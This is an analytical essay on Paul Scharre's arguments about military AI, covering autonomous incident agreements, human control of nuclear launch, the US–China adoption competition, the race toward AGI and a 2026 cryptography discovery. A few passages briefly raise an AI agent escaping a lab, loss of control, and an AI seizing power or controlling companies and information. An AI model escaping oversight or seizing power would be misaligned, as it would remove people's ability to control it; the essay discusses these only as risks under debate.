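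Horowitz and Scharre explored an "autonomous incidents agreement" to govern encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft. It would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments could agree that their autonomous vessels would fire only if fired upon. Other countries can observe a vessel's behaviour even though they cannot inspect its software. Such agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed similar ones for crewed ships and aircraft in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. Scharre says an autonomous incidents agreement would be meant for peacetime disputes and might not hold in war. As he told the Carnegie Council, the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, despite unease about the practice after the First World War.

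When 80,000 Hours asked Scharre for one binding international rule on AI in nuclear command, he chose human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is already US policy, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on it, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to join them. Compliance would be hard for other countries to verify, but he thinks that matters less than usual, because a government that considers automated launch unwise has no reason to copy one that cheats. The argument is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and so might find automatic retaliation attractive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident countries are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they should be to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces.

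Even if humans keep the launch decision, AI can still be used elsewhere in the nuclear system. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their argument from two years earlier that these other uses bring opportunities as well as risks. Scharre has suggested, for example, training a system to argue that an attack warning is a false alarm.

Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power supports one. He thinks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more promising. Soldiers can climb out of a tank that an autonomous weapon is attacking, but they "can't stop being a person". Militaries also need antipersonnel autonomous weapons less than ones that attack radars or ships. He concedes that the war in Ukraine has strengthened the military case for antipersonnel ones, since jamming there cuts the link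 between drones and their operators.

Scharre also wants militaries to build human circuit breakers into autonomous systems, so that a person has to act before an operation can continue past a set limit. This would contain some accidents but would not solve the problem of speed, because a force that waits for a human is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

### Whether caution hands rivals the lead

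Scharre argued in March 2026 that slow bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change hold back military AI, rather than policies and "hand-wringing about ethics." This was his answer to the objection that a country that tests carefully will fall behind one that does not. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identified eight bottlenecks by studying autonomous drones, which supports the view that removing any one obstacle would not be enough.

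Scharre wrote this during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had warned about the use of AI in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He agreed with the Pentagon that it needed to adopt AI faster, and wrote that its new strategy "rightly focuses on speed", but added that the processes for making sure AI works would need to catch up. In 2021 he had criticised Will Roper for putting so much emphasis on speed, but in 2026 he praised the Pentagon's strategy and did not mention that it uses the phrase "AI arms race".

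His answer is persuasive while paperwork takes longer than testing. If the Pentagon cuts the paperwork, testing will account for more of the remaining delay, and caution will noticeably slow the process. Horowitz and Scharre accept that rigorous testing takes longer. They think it produces better weapons and that the delay does little harm in peacetime, but that the trade-off becomes harder in war.

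## General-purpose AI and the race toward AGI

Scharre has argued since at least 2021 that the United States and China compete mainly over who uses AI best, and that inventing it first matters much less. His expectations of the technology have risen in that time, and by October 2025 he thought it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could transform society within a few decades. These two views are in tension, because AGI might be the one invention for which coming first is decisive.

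### What countries compete over

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre allows for a technology race, by which he means a race to adopt AI across whole economies. He compares it to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which lagged. Military power followed economic power. The example also suggests that a country can gain a great deal from other people's inventions, since Germany had not invented the steam engine. The idea that AI will have effects on that scale is still a guess, and Scharre called it "a hypothesis" in *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from early 2023.

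Most AI investment comes from private companies. Scharre notes that adding their spending to the Pentagon's would give a much larger total, but the phrase "arms race" would fit even less because most of the money does not go into weapons. He is right that a data centre for office software is not an arms purchase, and Wallace's definition counts only military spending. But the purpose of an investment is a poor guide to its military value. For example, Anthropic built Claude largely for commercial customers, and US Central Command used it in the war with Iran.

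*Four Battlegrounds* names four things that countries compete over: data, computing power, talent and institutions. Scharre leaves out algorithms because they are hard to keep secret, though he told 80,000 Hours that this could change if the leading labs stopped publishing. In the same interview he compared the two countries on each of the four:

| Factor | Who leads | Scharre's reasons |
|---|---|---|
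| Data | Neither | China's government collects more on its citizens, but American companies have users all over the world |
| Computing power | United States, by a wide margin | American technology is essential for making the most advanced chips |
| Talent | United States, if it stays open to immigrants | China produces more top AI researchers, but many of them move to America |
| Institutions | Neither | China can act faster, but open argument helps democracies correct mistakes |

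The American leads in talent and computing power both depend on policy. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate study, and that 90 percent of those who earned doctorates there stayed. Stricter immigration rules could end that. The lead in computing power depends on export controls, which the Trump administration loosened in January 2026 by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Scharre wants those sales banned again. He compares computing power to factory capacity in the industrial age, because a country that has copied a model still needs chips to run it for millions of users.

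### The adoption argument

Scharre calls the military AI contest an "adoption competition" because militaries adopt the technology much more slowly than rival labs catch up with each other. He told 80,000 Hours that the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. If Chinese labs trail American ones by six to twelve months, he argued, the American lead "means nothing" in war, because both militaries will have had access to the technology for years before either uses it well.

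The conclusion does not quite follow, because China's military takes time to adopt AI too. Say that American labs lead by L years, and that the American and Chinese militaries take A and C years to field what their own labs produce. The US military's lead in the AI it actually uses is then:

L + C − A years

If US labs are one year ahead of China's and both militaries take five years to adopt the technology, the US military is also one year ahead. If China's military takes only three years, the US military is one year behind. By Scharre's figures, adoption delays are long enough that a difference between them could outweigh the labs' lead, but he gives no estimate of China's delay and says it is unclear which side is better at adoption.

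Historical examples support Scharre's view that a short technological lead usually decides little. Americans invented the aeroplane, but this gave them no meaningful advantage by the Second World War. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre (2026) also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years.

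In *Losing the War of the Future*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2026, he applied the argument to both drones and AI. Cheap drones need no special technology, yet Ukraine was making four million a year while the US Army was acquiring 50,000. In AI he saw "essentially technological parity", with Chinese companies only a few months behind, partly because they trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Sebastian Mallaby took a similar view of the civilian contest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), suggesting that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

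Scharre's essay also contains evidence that five to ten years is too long an estimate of how long militaries take to adopt some software. The US military used large language models to choose targets and plan strikes in Iran little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. More than a million users have tried such models on Pentagon networks. Such software needs no new factory, and people can start using it before anyone has redesigned their unit. If both militaries adopted AI within months, the difference between their delays would usually be small and the labs' lead would matter more. So if the Pentagon took Scharre's advice to adopt AI faster, it would weaken his reason for discounting that lead.

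By June 2026, Scharre put more value on a lead. He wanted Washington to extend a three-month advantage to 18 months through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, to give cybersecurity experts and the military more time. He did not expect the advantage to last, and described it as a small lead in "a constant race".

The argument is relevant to how carefully AI companies can work. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI, according to Lawfare, a law and security site. But if slow adoption delays the US military's use of AI by five years, a few more months of testing at a lab should make little difference to it in war. This response to Vance is weaker wherever people can use a new model immediately.

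### How Scharre's view of AGI has changed

Scharre devoted a chapter of *Army of None*, "Summoning the Demon", to AGI. He treated how to build it as speculative and reported that experts' forecasts for its arrival ranged from within a decade to never. He thought it was possible because human brains show that general intelligence can exist. In a September 2017 interview, *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence*, he had described the history of AI as cycles of hype and disappointment, but said the previous five years had brought intense progress.

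In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre set aside the fear of machines rising up against people, at least for the near future. He compared AI to a "Cambrian explosion of intelligence", but concentrated on how armies and police forces could use it. The book's main weakness is that he said little about what would happen if AI took over work it could not yet do, such as AI research itself. Someone who expected that would worry less about Pentagon procurement and more about chips and basic research. They might also object to the word "battlegrounds" for what are mostly resources.

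Later in 2023 Scharre sounded more worried. He told TIME that there might one day be "some AI systems that we simply shouldn't build", though he added that nobody yet knew. This goes further than his advice on testing, because a system may still be dangerous after a state has tested it thoroughly.

By October 2025 Scharre's timelines had shortened. He told 80,000 Hours that developments he would once have expected by 2040 were already happening, and he was struck that even critics of AI now put AGI only ten years away. He said forecasts that deep learning was about to stall had been "consistently wrong so far". He was most afraid of AI that helped people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. National security specialists still tended to dismiss the idea of an AI agent escaping from a lab as a film plot, but he recalled them saying the same of drone swarms 15 years earlier.

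Scharre remained impatient with accounts in which AGI arrives and "magic happens". An AI that improved itself would still need factories, materials and time to change the physical world. When Rodriguez asked whether an AI or a small group could seize power, Scharre asked how it would happen. He thought taking over a political system would probably require a more networked society and far more automated armed forces. He was more concerned that an AI or a few people might gain control of large companies or the information the public sees.

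Scharre now takes AGI more seriously and expects it sooner, but he still doubts that intelligence quickly turns into power. His forecast that a battlefield singularity is 30 or 40 years away reflects that doubt. It is hard to reconcile with AGI arriving in ten years, unless armies remain slow to change even after AGI exists.

Some causes of delay, such as pilots' attachment to flying, would probably outlast AGI, but others might not. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations about a test in which US Marines tried to reach a robot that researchers had trained to detect people walking. Two Marines somersaulted towards it, one crept up under a cardboard box and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the Marines who took part. Armies have good reason to be slow to adopt a machine like that. A system with human-level understanding would notice a moving box, so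 armies would have less reason to wait.

### Whether the first state to reach AGI would dominate

The opposing view is that AGI would break the pattern of earlier inventions because it could improve itself. A company with an AI as good as its own researchers could run thousands of copies to build the next version faster, then use that version to build another. A lead of a few months could grow into a very large gap in ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the possible result a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough for one group to dominate the world. Counting the lead in months, as Scharre does, could hide such a gap. An army one year behind in the 1950s had nearly the same tanks as its rival, but a one-year lag could matter much more if AI were improving itself.

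Jacob Stokes, a colleague of Scharre's, takes up the question in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He does not predict whether AGI will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists. He proposes five ways in which it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
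- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Loss of control could hurt the country that built AGI first, so not everything on the list favors the winner. Stokes argues that dominance would not be automatic, because a state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European security, also argues that having advanced AI does not guarantee a strategic advantage. This is Scharre's adoption argument extended to AGI. It is persuasive about factories and armies, but less so about work that AGI could do entirely on computers, including the research that might widen the lead.

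Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find almost all of its weapons at once, including mobile launchers and submarines, and shoot down any missiles that survived. He thinks this is extremely unlikely, even with AI. The defender might be less sure, though, and might build more missiles or become more ready to launch them early.

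A lead might also be short because rivals copy. Scharre cites Chinese companies, which have kept close to American ones through distillation. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so if a lab kept AGI for its own use, a rival would have to steal it or develop it independently. Past copying of public models is therefore limited evidence of how fast AGI would spread.

It may not even be clear who has reached AGI first. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Stokes acknowledges that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, which would make it hard to distinguish a state that has it from one that is close. A government could then claim victory too early, or fear that it had already lost.

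Stokes nevertheless writes of a "race toward AGI" and thinks it could increase the risk of war. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not guided by it as Silicon Valley is. He wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. Preparing to steal it makes sense only if the United States could still catch up after losing the race. He also recommends talks with China, for which Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel in May.

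In the CNAS report *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel argued for decisive American superiority over China in AI, a much more ambitious goal than the temporary lead Scharre thinks Washington can hold. If Scharre is right about how fast AI spreads, the United States could spend heavily on Drexel's goal and still not reach it. But if AI begins to improve itself, a temporary lead might be worth far more than Scharre supposes.

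### The cryptography case

Cyber operations are a hard test for the adoption argument, and Scharre has always treated them as an exception to his slow timelines. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new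 and valid and affected algorithms now in use.

An army that gets a better drone has to buy thousands of them and train people to use them, but an intelligence agency that learns how to break a code may need only computers and intercepted messages, including ones it recorded years ago. For codebreaking, the five-year delay that makes the labs' lead unimportant in Scharre's example could shrink to weeks. Codebreaking could also help in battle, as it did in the Second World War, when Allied codebreakers read German naval messages and helped convoys steer around submarines.

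Slow adoption helps the attacker here, because the victims have to adopt something new. Scharre notes that organisations often fail to install available software patches. Replacing cryptography is harder than installing a patch, since both ends of a connection have to change. Scharre made a related point in June 2026, when he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for giving defenders early access to models that could find flaws in software. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had estimated that comparable abilities would be widely available within 12 to 18 months, so the head start was useful only to defenders who acted quickly.

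The case is not evidence of a decisive advantage. Bloomingbit, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The Record reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. A government would have reason to do that if it expected others to make the same discovery. Two companies made it separately, which suggests that others could too.

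Even so, a lead of six to twelve months would matter. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had moved up their switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027. If Chinese labs found the same weaknesses a year after the American ones, the two companies would be ready, but an organisation that took three years to switch would be exposed for two years.
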